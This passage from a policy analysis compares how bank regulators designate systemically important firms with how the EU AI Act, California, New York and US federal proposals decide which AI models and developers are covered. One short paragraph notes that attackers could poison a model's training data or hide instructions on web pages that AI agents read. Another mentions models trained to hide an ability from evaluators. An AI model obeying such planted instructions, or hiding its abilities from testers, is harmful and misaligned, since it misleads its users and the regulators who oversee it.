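A company can appeal to the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), which applies the same standards as for an ordinary designation. Zions appealed in April 2018, and FSOC (2018) granted the appeal in September. It found Zions too small and too simple to threaten the financial system. Zions ranked last of the 40 large banking groups that reported the data for a G-SIB score, with 4 points against JPMorgan Chase's 467. It had no foreign operations, its market shares were small, and deposit insurance protected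 many of its customers. The bank would also remain under close supervision by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which had ten examiners assigned to it, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation could close it under the usual rules for failed banks.

The merger barely made Zions safer, although a failure would be easier to manage with one company instead of two. Zions won its appeal because it had never been very dangerous. Congress had reached a similar view in May, while the appeal was pending, and raised the asset threshold for banks. Morgan Lewis' *Thanks to Dodd-Frank* (2018) explains that Zions was then no longer systemically important under the ordinary rule, but its merger would still have triggered section 117.

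FSOC decided that the surviving bank counted as having "ceased" to be a holding company, even though the bank itself had never been one. Otherwise, any company could escape by merging into a subsidiary. FSOC agreed to hear the appeal before the merger only because Zions had signed a binding agreement, and it required Zions to complete the merger within 90 days. These conditions kept a company from getting approval for a vague plan and then doing something else.

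### Foreign banks move assets into their branches

A rule that took effect in July 2016 required foreign banks with at least $50 billion in US "non-branch" assets to put their American subsidiaries under a single US holding company, supervised by the Federal Reserve and subject to American capital requirements. A subsidiary is a separate company, while a branch is legally part of the foreign bank. As the law firm Chapman explains, branches stay outside the holding company, so their assets did not count toward the $50 billion.

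This gave banks a simple way to get below the threshold. Suppose a bank has $54 billion in its American subsidiaries and $30 billion in its New York branch. If it moves $5 billion of loans from the subsidiaries to the branch, the subsidiaries' total falls to $49 billion and the bank avoids the requirement, even though it still has $84 billion in the United States and the same borrowers.

Some banks cut their subsidiaries' assets enough to avoid the rule, according to BIS's *The new US intermediate holding companies*. Five others had to set up new holding companies, but then reduced the assets in them. They appear to have moved some of those assets to branches in the United States and offshore.

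*Foreign banks' asset reallocation* (Paligorova and Temesvary, 2021) tests whether the rule was responsible. It compares affected banks with foreign banks that already had American holding companies and so had less to gain from moving assets. The affected banks' assets under US regulation fell substantially, by roughly 45 percent if the paper's chart uses natural logarithms, while the comparison group's rose slightly. The decline began in 2015, before the deadline. The affected banks moved some assets to branches in the United States and some out of the country.

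The comparison makes it likely that the rule caused much of the shift, although earlier research had mixed results. It is less clear whether the shift was harmful. A branch can draw on its parent's whole balance sheet, and the parent has its own supervisor at home. But Paligorova and Temesvary point out that American regulators have limited oversight of the growing assets in these branches. If a foreign parent got into trouble, those regulators would have less control over a larger part of its American business.

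The current rule, in the eCFR, still sets the threshold at $50 billion in non-branch assets. Averaging a bank's assets makes it harder to get below the threshold by reducing them for a day, but assets kept in a branch all year still don't count. Regulators could close that gap by counting both kinds of assets. The rule would then cover some banks that operate in the US almost entirely through branches, where a holding company over subsidiaries would do little.

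### Lower scores at the end of the year

The G-SIB score has depended largely on a bank's figures at the end of its financial year. A bank can therefore lower its score by cutting back certain activities in late December and resuming them in January, a practice called window dressing.

Suppose Bank A, the invented bank from the earlier example, has a score of 332, just inside the bucket that starts at 330. If it lets 12 percent of its privately traded derivatives lapse before the end of the year, its score falls to 329. The extra capital it must hold drops by 0.5 percentage points, or €4 billion, even if it rebuilds the derivatives a week later.

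Real banks behave in much this way. The ECB (2018) found that G-SIBs and other banks that had to report lowered their overall scores at year-end relative to the rest of the sample, mainly by cutting back in capital markets. A later ECB working paper, quoted in Clarus' *The GSIB Framework and Window Dressing*, found stronger effects at banks that had more to gain and at banks whose balance sheets were easier to adjust. Both patterns fit deliberate avoidance better than a general holiday slowdown, which would affect banks whether or not they had a reason to lower their scores.

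The practice also affects which banks are designated. Research reported by Investment Executive estimated EU banks' scores for each quarter and found that the official year-end scores were consistently lower. Some banks reduced their capital requirements this way, and a few appear to have avoided G-SIB status in some years.

Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024), in *Arbitraging the G-SIB framework*, provide the best evidence on cause. Banks might shrink at the end of the year for other reasons, such as taxes or quiet markets. The researchers used detailed data on individual banks and a difference-in-differences method, which compares how behaviour changed after a rule arrived at banks with more and less reason to respond to it. They attribute about half of the year-end fall in privately traded derivatives to the G-SIB rules. That half equals 3 to 5 percent of global activity, or up to about €30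 trillion. (This is the face value of the contracts, which is far more than anyone could lose on them.)

A bank that window-dresses is just as dangerous for most of the year, and its temporary withdrawal from repo markets can also cause trouble. Banks and investors use repos to get short-term cash. Many repos last only a few days, so a bank can easily let them expire. The ECB (2023) shows that large European banks' repo volumes and repo rates fall sharply at year-end. It also notes that moving up one bucket can raise a bank's capital requirement by a percentage point. The Federal Reserve's proposal to use steps of 0.1 percentage points would reduce the reward for getting just below a threshold, but a bank could still gain a little by lowering its score.

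Reporting averages deals with the problem more directly. The Basel Committee found large year-end adjustments in its own research, according to FX Markets' *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on bank 'window dressing'*. In 2024, the Committee proposed that banks report most of their figures as averages over the year.

How well an average works depends on how often banks take measurements. Suppose a bank normally has €100 billion in repos but cuts them to €70 billion for the last five days of the year.

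| Method | Reported figure |
|---|---|
| Year-end figure | €70 billion |
| Average of four quarter-ends | €92.5 billion |
| Average of twelve month-ends | €97.5 billion |
| Daily average | €99.6 billion |

If the bank also cut its repos at the end of the other three quarters, the quarterly average would fall to €70 billion again. To get a daily average that low, it would have to cut its repos by an average of 30 percent over the whole year, which really would lower its risk. Daily figures cost more to collect, especially for assets that are hard to value, so it makes sense to require them first for the items that banks can change quickly.

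### When avoidance is the policy working

Companies may reduce their risk to stay below a threshold or avoid designation. If a lender stops funding itself with overnight loans to avoid supervision, the public gets much of the protection that supervision would provide, without the cost. Officials should not treat that as evasion, even if the company says it wanted to escape the rules.

It is therefore more useful to ask whether the danger that justified the rule has fallen, and whether it stays lower between measurements, than to ask about the company's motive. GE Capital meets both tests. A bank that shrinks for the last week of December fails the second. Foreign banks that moved loans to their branches clearly reduced the figure the rule measures, but it is much less clear that they reduced the risk.

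Officials also need to track the businesses a company sells or spins off. Synchrony left with $87 billion of GE Capital's assets, but as a separate, regulated lender it had a G-SIB score of only 8 in 2016. MetLife's case is less reassuring. While fighting its designation, MetLife decided to spin off much of its American retail insurance business as Brighthouse Financial. The spin-off made MetLife nearly 20 percent smaller. FSOC's Zions decision included a model of how much damage various companies would do if a fall in the value of their assets forced them to sell those assets quickly. Brighthouse ranked seventh, just ahead of U.S. Bancorp, and MetLife ranked tenth.

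The model leaves out how easily customers can withdraw their money, so it does not prove that Brighthouse was the more dangerous company. But its results suggest that a good part of the risk moved out of MetLife but stayed in the financial system. Splitting a company helps if only one of the parts fails. If both parts hold similar bonds and the same shock hits them, together they may sell as much as the original company would have.

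FSOC must review a designated company every year, but that duty ends with the designation. If a released company returns to its old business, FSOC has to notice and then repeat the whole process. A designating body could instead require a released company to keep reporting a few key figures, such as its short-term funding, for several years, and reopen the case if those figures rise above an agreed level.

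### Clauses against evasion

FSOC has never used section 113(c) of Dodd-Frank, which lets it disregard a corporate arrangement made to avoid coverage. All four of its designations used the ordinary power, which has a lower standard and does not depend on a firm's motive.

Article 13 of the EU's Digital Markets Act has a similar clause. A platform company may not divide its services, by contract, technology or any other means, to stay below the thresholds for gatekeepers. The European Commission can demand information when it suspects such a split, and can designate the company despite it. Other parts of the article stop existing gatekeepers from undermining their duties by indirect means. The Commission does not appear to have designated any company for splitting up its services. ByteDance, for example, met the thresholds openly and argued that they were misleading.

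Such clauses may have deterred some schemes that never became public. But they are hard to use, because almost any restructuring has a plausible business purpose, and GE Capital's had four. A company with good lawyers will record its commercial reasons before it restructures, and officials would have to show that those reasons were not the real ones.

Section 117 avoids this difficulty. It applied to Zions automatically, whatever the company's motives, and left Zions to show that it was harmless. But it covers only companies that met the size and bailout tests years ago, so the list can never grow. A broader version could keep any designated company and its successors under supervision after a restructuring until they showed that the risk had fallen. Some harmless companies would face an unnecessary review, but Zions's review took less than five months.

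## How AI laws now decide who is covered

AI lawmakers have borrowed most of the methods that regulators use for banks and insurers. The EU's AI Act uses a compute threshold to create a rebuttable presumption that a model is covered, and it also lets the European Commission designate individual models. California and New York set thresholds that developers apply to themselves. US federal officials use a secret test of hacking ability. The same model can therefore face the heaviest duties in the EU but none in California.

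### The EU's presumption of systemic risk

EU law classifies models and then places duties on each model's "provider," usually the company that developed it. The rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, began to apply on August 2, 2025. Every provider has basic duties, such as keeping technical documentation. The provider of a model with "systemic risk" must also reduce the model's risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. To find those risks, it must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave.

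Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities," meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has these capabilities. The capability standard is relative, like a G-SIB score, but the compute threshold is fixed, so it becomes a less accurate test of which models meet the standard as the most advanced models improve. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP would have been among the most advanced in 2023. A new model trained with the same compute in 2026 would probably be far behind, but the Act would still presume that it has high-impact capabilities.

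The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Providers reserve chips long before they finish training, so the two weeks can start before the model crosses the threshold. If a provider approves a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP in March and expects to finish in August, it should notify the Commission in March or soon after. If it does not, the Commission can designate the model when it finds out.

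Developers also have to know which operations to count. The preamble to the AI Act includes all computation meant to improve the model before release, such as pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training material that another model writes). California counts the original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, but does not mention synthetic data. Suppose a developer uses 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP for the main run, 10^25 for reinforcement learning and 10^25 to generate synthetic data. The total under the European method is 1.05 × 10^26. If California leaves out the synthetic data, its total is 9.5 × 10^25, just below the state's threshold of 10^26. The effective gap between the two thresholds would then be slightly more than their nominal factor of ten.

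When a provider notifies the Commission, it can rebut the presumption with well-supported arguments that its model, "exceptionally" and because of its specific characteristics, does not present systemic risk. This burden resembles the one ByteDance failed to meet under the Digital Markets Act, but an AI developer may have an easier case because the law defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the best models. A developer whose new model scores well below the leaders on respected tests can argue that the model lacks those capabilities, however much compute it used. If the projection of 357 models above the threshold by 2030 is right, the Commission will either hear this argument often or have to raise the threshold.

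### The Commission's power below the threshold

The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII of the Act lists seven criteria for the decision. Three concern how the developer built the model:

- the number of parameters, which are the internal values that training adjusts
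- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or signs of it such as cost, time and energy use

The Commission also considers two criteria about what the model can do: the kinds of input and output it handles, and its results on capability tests, including how independently it works and which tools it can use. The remaining criteria are the numbers of business users and registered end users. Once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to a model, the Act presumes it has a high impact on the European market.

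The criteria, like the ten factors FSOC must consider, have no weights. The Commission must conclude that the model has "capabilities or an impact" equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The word "or" suggests that very wide use could justify designating even a fairly ordinary model. A developer would probably contest that reading, because the Act also defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities.

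If the Commission designates a model under Annex XIII, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but it must give detailed new reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months to ask again. The Act has no matching procedure for a model that crossed the compute threshold and later fell behind the frontier, although its provider has a better argument for having the classification removed. In either case, the provider can challenge the Commission's decision in the EU courts.

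The Commission can raise or lower the threshold through a "delegated act," a regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of member states objects, normally within three months. It can also use delegated acts to add benchmarks and amend the Annex XIII criteria. The Act requires it to consider improvements in algorithms and hardware efficiency. This procedure makes the European threshold much easier to update than one that only a legislature can change.

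So far the Commission has mostly explained the rules. Its July 2025 guidelines suggest that a model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP will usually count as general-purpose if it can generate text, images or video. The Commission could enforce the duties, including by fining providers, only from August 2, 2026. The threshold for systemic risk is still 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission does not appear to have designated any model below it. It is still unclear how much evidence the Commission would want before designating a small developer's model, or whether the courts would accept it.

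### California, New York and Illinois

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes signs of a consensus on regulating frontier models by having developers adopt and publish safety frameworks. There is less agreement about which developers to cover.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers "frontier developers," meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model with more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

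Under SB 53, all frontier developers must publish basic information about each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a safety framework, and send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation apply only to large frontier developers, so those below the revenue line face no fine under the law for ignoring their duties.

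The revenue test is meant to spare small companies, but revenue is a poor measure of size in this industry. A start-up could raise $3 billion from investors, spend most of it on one training run and have nothing to sell for two years. It would stay in the lighter tier throughout, even with a model as large as those of the leading laboratories. If it then earned $600 million in 2028, it would not become a large frontier developer until January 2029.

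Under SB 53, each developer counts its computing operations and revenue to decide which tier it belongs to, and no official designates it. If the attorney general disagrees, the two sides can dispute the figures in court. The state cannot add a dangerous model that fell below the compute threshold or exempt a developer for showing that its model is harmless.

Only the California legislature can change the definitions, but the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update them by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. The department must consider thresholds used elsewhere, how early a developer can tell that the law applies, and whether outsiders can verify that it does. Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect California's choices in carrying out the law to affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad.

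New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on training compute. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amend it, and the amended law uses California's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. The change affects the start-up with $3 billion and no sales, which the original spending test would have covered. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator, will oversee large developers.

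The Illinois law, like the other two, deals with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute.

### The secret benchmark

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, covers individual models that reach a certain level of "advanced cyber capabilities" on a classified benchmark. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* gives the ability to find or exploit software flaws at scale as an example of such capabilities. The order has no compute threshold or revenue test. A model that could help build a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

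A White House order gave agencies until August 1 to set the level for a "covered frontier model." It states that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) shall make "such a determination" after consulting other officials. This could mean that the director sets the level, decides whether each model reaches it, or both. Tech Policy Press reads it as giving the director the final decision about each model. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that the director leads an intelligence agency, and that the White House could have chosen a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

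The steps that follow from the label are supposed to be voluntary. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners," whom the developer and the government choose together. The access period ends with that limited release, so the public might get the model weeks or months later. Under the order, this part does not authorize a mandatory licence or approval for new models.

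Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a think tank, objected that the labelling is not voluntary. He said the NSA decides using "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest," and that a developer can decline only the later step of handing over access (Breaking Defense, 2026). The order supports most of this complaint. Officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate," and the order expressly creates no rights enforceable against the government. It has no procedure for disputing or removing a label.

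Koopman's point applies best to models already on sale, which the NSA can test without asking anyone. The NSA would usually need the developer's help to test an unreleased model. A developer that did not join the voluntary framework might therefore avoid the label until release, when the government's early access would no longer be useful.

Keeping the test questions secret makes it harder for developers to train their models to hide an ability. But without knowing the passing level, a company planning next year's product cannot tell whether it will have to set aside 30 days. It can ask about a model in development, but it cannot check the answer or predict how officials will treat its next model. Officials can also change the level at any time without telling the public.

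The voluntary framework was still unpublished in September, and by December the administration seems to have gone beyond the order's text in practice. Hashim and colleagues wrote that a bill requiring government approval before release would "in effect" formalize the administration's current approach. If so, developers are waiting for permission that the order says they do not need. They may have good reasons to agree to hold back a model, particularly if they sell to the government and remember what happened to Anthropic. But an informal request leaves a developer with less protection than a formal designation, because the developer has no published criteria to hold officials to and may struggle to show a court that there was any decision to review.

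### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed public definitions in Congress are in the July 2026 text of the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill, and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is one of the co-sponsors. In September it was pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. Trahan has a revised version that may have different thresholds, and Obernolte has not formally signed on to it.

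The July text defines a frontier model by California's threshold of 10^26 operations and sorts the companies that train such models into three tiers. It counts the revenue and AI spending of a developer and its affiliates over the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion |
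| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

A large developer would have to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor to check that the developer follows it. A very large developer would also need an assessment from an "independent verification organization" licensed by the Commerce Department.

Spending is a better guide than revenue to how much AI a company is building. It includes training, fine-tuning, security and testing, however the company accounts for them. But a company has to meet both tests, so the start-up with $3 billion and no sales would again stay in the lowest tier. A developer would recalculate its figures on the first day of each month. Each calculation covers three years, so cutting back for one quarter would make little difference, whereas banks lower their G-SIB scores by making adjustments at year-end.

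A new under secretary of commerce for AI security could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. The under secretary would review the thresholds at least every two years and publish the result. Any increase would take effect at least 180 days after the final rule is published.

The power to raise the threshold but not lower it conflicts with the bill's instructions. The under secretary is supposed to set thresholds that include the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and exclude the rest, taking account of more efficient algorithms. If developers learned to reach today's most dangerous abilities with a tenth of the compute, the threshold would have to fall from 10^26 to 10^25 to keep covering those abilities. The under secretary could not lower it, so Congress would have to pass another law.

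The drafting of this power also needs fixing, because it refers to thresholds in lettered subsections of section 2, such as "subsection (l)," while the July text numbers its definitions. Each letter's place in the alphabet gives the number of the right definition, so a court would probably see what Congress meant. But a company facing heavier duties could easily use the mismatch to contest them.

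The definition of "catastrophic risk" affects coverage indirectly, because the under secretary would adjust the thresholds to match it. The July text defines it as a risk that a single incident of certain kinds will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that an earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, left out the words "single incident." If an AI model carried out 10,000 separate thefts of $200,000 each, the damage would total $2 billion, but no one theft would come near the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion limit.

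The July bill would also give the Commerce secretary an emergency power to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would need a written finding, last 90 days and be renewable. But the power would apply only to frontier developers, so it would not cover a model trained with less than 10^26 operations, even in an emergency.

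### The other federal proposals

The two newer bills would give the government more power over models, but their sponsors' announcements describe coverage only in general terms. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. The bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. His news release, carried by Targeted News Service, refers to "the most advanced--and most dangerous--AI development."

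Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November and a discussion draft on December 2. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) refers to "frontier models" and "frontier labs" without defining either by a number. Jacobs calls the proposal "built to adapt as the technology changes." According to Hashim and colleagues, government evaluators working inside the companies would test models before internal or public use. Beyer said the sponsors still wanted comments on the text.

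The definition deserves at least as much of that comment as the powers do. A licence requirement is the heaviest duty in any of these proposals, so it would create the largest gap in treatment between a covered developer and a nearly identical exempt one. It also matters whether the regulator can change the definition without Congress, which may need years to correct a mistake.

A federal definition would matter even more if the law replaced state rules. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators had a draft that would replace state rules, impose a duty of care on AI companies, and let the government block unsafe models. If such a law used a narrower definition than California's, some developers would lose their state duties without gaining federal ones. None of the three main December proposals would override stronger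 state laws, so a developer that one of them did not cover could still have duties in California or New York.

### The rules side by side

| Rule | Unit | Trigger | Who decides | How to contest it | Who can change the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Model | More than 10^25 FLOP (presumption), or a decision using seven criteria | Provider notifies; Commission can designate | Rebuttal, reassessment in some cases, EU courts | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects |
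| California SB 53 | Developer of a frontier model | More than 10^26 operations; heavier tier above $500 million in yearly revenue | Developer | Dispute the figures if the attorney general sues | Legislature, with yearly advice |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Developer of a frontier model | Same thresholds as California | Developer | Dispute the figures if the attorney general sues | Legislature |
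| Executive Order 14409 | Model | Secret level of cyber ability | NSA director | No procedure | Federal officials, in secret |
| FRONTIER Act, July text (not law) | Developer of a frontier model | More than 10^26 operations; heavier tiers by revenue and spending | Developer | Dispute the figures | Commerce official, upward only; otherwise Congress |

Of the entries, only the EU law and the executive order let an official single out a model that used little compute. The European Commission must apply published criteria, and the provider can challenge a designation in court and later ask for a reassessment. The executive order puts none of these constraints on the NSA director, but the director can only apply a label whose consequences are officially voluntary.

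### Three invented developers

Laboratory A is a large American company that sells access to its models around the world. Firm B is a small American company that has found a very efficient way to train models, and its model finds software flaws about as well as A's. Developer C, based outside the EU and the United States, publishes an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Both B and C have users in Europe.

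| | Laboratory A | Firm B | Developer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 5 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^25 |
| Revenue last year | $20 billion | $12 million | $900 million |
| AI spending over 36 months | $40 billion | $60 million | $2 billion |
| **Result under each rule** | | | |
| EU AI Act | Presumed to have systemic risk | Basic duties, unless it meets the capability test or the Commission designates it | Presumed to have systemic risk |
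| California and New York | Heavier tier | Not covered | Not covered |
| Executive Order 14409 | Covered if it reaches the secret level | Covered if it reaches the secret level | Covered if it reaches the secret level |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Very large frontier developer | Not covered | Not covered |

Every rule that uses compute covers Laboratory A, and the secret test probably would too. The rules differ if A trains a stronger model and keeps it for its own research. California requires A to report on catastrophic risks from internal use, and the FRONTIER Act's emergency power would also cover that use. In the EU, most duties depend on placing a model on the market, and the EU AI Act's preamble excludes purely internal uses that are not essential to a product or service and do not affect people's rights. A could therefore have to report to California on its most capable model but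 have few or no duties to the European Commission, although the EU has the lower compute threshold.

Firm B is the hardest case, because its model may be as dangerous as A's in the one respect that the executive order measures. B used a twenty-fifth of the compute needed for coverage in California and New York, and neither state has a way to add it to the covered firms, however alarming its test results. The FRONTIER Act would not help either, since officials could not lower the threshold or issue an emergency order against B.

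The EU has two ways to cover B. If B's model matches the most advanced models across all capabilities, it has high-impact capabilities under the basic definition in Article 51, and B should notify the Commission regardless of how much compute it used. B's lawyers would reply that the model is ordinary at everything except finding software flaws. The Commission could then designate the model under Annex XIII, using its test results. B has few users and a small training run, so it would score low on most of the other criteria, and the Commission would need strong evidence about that one ability. The Commission would also have to learn about B, perhaps through the scientific panel. Once it had jurisdiction, it could demand safeguards and, if necessary, ask B to restrict or withdraw the model.

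The NSA might act faster, because its benchmark tests the skill that makes B's model worrying. But B could decline to give early access, and the order does not authorize the government to stop the release. The order therefore gives officials less formal power over B than the other American rules do, although it identifies B most accurately.

Developer C falls between the European threshold and the American one. In the EU, publishing the weights for free would normally exempt C from some duties, but a model with systemic risk loses that exemption. C must also appoint a representative in the EU, a requirement that works as long as C wants European customers. If the Commission ordered C to withdraw the model, C could take down its own copy, but thousands of others might remain on computers C does not control.

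C's position in America could change with its next model. Suppose that model uses 2 × 10^26 operations, a little over three times as many as the last, and C's revenue and spending stay the same. California and New York would then place C in their heavier tier because it earns more than $500 million a year. Under the July FRONTIER Act, C would be only in the middle tier because it spends far less than $10 billion, so it would not need a licensed verifier. Either way, the authorities might struggle to collect a penalty from a company with no staff or property in the United States.

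The executive order fits C badly in a different way. The NSA can download the published model and test it as thoroughly as it likes without C's cooperation, but by then anyone else can too. The 30 days of early access that the order offers no longer serve their purpose, because officials would learn how dangerous the model was at about the same time as the people who might misuse it.

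## Whether to classify the model, the developer or the dependence on it

"Systemically important AI" can refer to two dangers. A widely used AI service might fail and stop the hospitals, banks and software companies that rely on it. Or a model might help someone attack those same hospitals even while the service is working and its developer is profitable. For the first danger, a regulator needs to know who depends on the service, and for the second, what the model can do.

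### Two harms, two lists

FSOC can designate a company under either of two standards. The distress standard concerns the damage a company's troubles would do to others, so it fits the danger that an AI service will fail, as long as "distress" includes a technical breakdown as well as a shortage of money. The activities standard can apply to a healthy company, so it fits the danger that a working model will cause harm. FSOC has never relied on the activities standard, so finance has little experience to guide people who mainly fear what a model can do.

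The two standards produce different lists of AI companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably be on both, because they have strong models and many customers. Oracle might be only on the dependence list. Britain has already designated an Oracle subsidiary for the cloud services it provides to finance, but Oracle developed none of the seven frontier models that Sexton listed in May. A company that sells hospital software built on an old, unremarkable model could also be only on the dependence list.

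Z.ai, a Chinese developer, is a candidate for the danger list. It publishes the weights of its GLM models, so anyone can run them. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that the safeguards on GLM-5.2 allow it to help develop software exploits. But if Z.ai went bankrupt, customers running their own copies might hardly notice. A laboratory that kept its best model for internal research would also belong only on the danger list, since no customers would depend on it.

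An attacker could slip malicious material into a popular model's training data, or hide instructions on web pages that AI agents read. This can cause damage even if the model has no dangerous abilities and its developer is financially healthy, and the damage grows with the number of users. A dependence list should therefore cover corrupted services as well as interrupted ones.

### The case for classifying developers

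*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that a frontier AI law should cover large developers instead of particular models. It compares AI companies with drug makers and banks. Regulators can approve a drug as a product because it usually stays as safe as it was when it left the factory. They supervise banks as institutions because a problem inside a bank can make its safe products risky overnight. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI is more like banking, because the technology changes quickly and attackers keep finding new ways to subvert it.

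Some dangers at an AI company don't come from any one model. An employee could sabotage the company's safety systems, a foreign government could steal an algorithm and use it to train powerful models, or managers could secretly abolish an internal safeguard. Models can also be more dangerous together. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with a highly capable agent that lacks secret information about biological weapons and a much weaker model that contains it. A regulator that examined each model separately might miss the risk of using them together. Hundreds of small models working together could pose a similar problem if each one fell below a compute threshold.

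A rule that covers models also has to define when a changed model counts as a new one. Developers constantly adjust their models, combine them and add software to them, and requiring a report on every small change would be unworkable. If the law covered companies instead, a developer could report at regular intervals on any major new abilities it had found, and separately on any decision likely to add a lot of capability or risk.

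Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger, a company would be a "covered frontier developer" if it spent more than $1 billion on research and development (R&D) for advanced, general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or planned to do so in the current one. The second condition would cover the start-up with $3 billion and no sales that California leaves in its lighter tier, if it planned to spend enough of that money on such R&D that year.

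They also allow for a mixed trigger, and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which wants AI to be a critical infrastructure sector, has since proposed one. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 blueprint for federal law, would cover a developer only if it had started training a model of at least 10^26 FLOP and had spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The spending threshold is much lower than $1 billion, but the compute threshold would still exclude a company with a small, efficient model.

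### How well compute tracks ability

Ball and Ramakrishnan's case depends partly on their claim that training compute is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. They point to o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024 after training it to reason through a question before answering. Its answers improved with more computing power and time. The much smaller o1-mini outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics, and it almost certainly took less than 10^26 FLOP to train.

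Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, examined the same change with writers from Google DeepMind. It compared o1, at its highest reasoning setting, with GPT-4o, which it thinks o1 was based on. Scores rose from 48 to 77 percent on difficult science questions and from 50 to 95 percent on hard mathematics problems. OpenAI probably used less than a tenth as much compute for the extra training as it had for GPT-4o's initial training. Epoch AI thinks the scores would barely have changed if OpenAI had used that compute for more initial training instead.

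A simple compute total can also miss some of the training behind a model's abilities. Developers can train a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher," which gives the student abilities that its own training run would not have produced. A regulator who counts only the student's training will underestimate those abilities. Counting the teacher's training too would be fairer in that respect, but every small model taught by a very large one might then cross the threshold.

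Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 needed less training compute than its predecessor, though it did better on many useful tasks. Over roughly the same period, OpenAI's projected spending on R&D compute, including experiments, rose from about $5 billion to $9 billion a year. OpenAI therefore seemed to be shrinking when measured by its latest model, even though the company as a whole was growing. This is good evidence for Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, although Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs.

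The best evidence for compute comes from Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They compared training compute with scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of language models, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They separated the effect of compute from industry-wide progress, the developer's own techniques and factors specific to each model. Compute accounted for 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier, but it explained only about a third of the differences across all 809 models.

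Away from the frontier, efficiency varied greatly. Even within one company, some models got over 40 times as much performance from their compute as others. Among the major developers, the compute needed to reach one modest score fell by a factor of 50 over the period. A regulator who saw only total training compute could therefore badly misjudge a smaller model's performance.

The frontier result may also be less reliable than it looks. GPT-4.5 was the top model at the end of the study, but GPT-5 overtook it on many tasks within months, apparently with less compute. Mertens and colleagues calculated compute from model size and the amount of training data, which may leave out much of the later reasoning training. A model can also do well on a broad test without being especially good at hacking or biology.

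More recent releases show how much developers can gain without a new initial training run. Z.ai's August 2026 model, GLM-5.3, used the same base model as GLM-5.2. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai said that "every gain comes from post-training," the stage after the initial run. If that base model was below a compute threshold, Z.ai could have added a good deal of ability while staying below it.

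A threshold based on how much compute chatbots need is of little use to a regulator assessing a specialized model. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) discusses a protein-design model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold. The paper argues that the European Commission could still designate the model because it is among the most capable of its kind.

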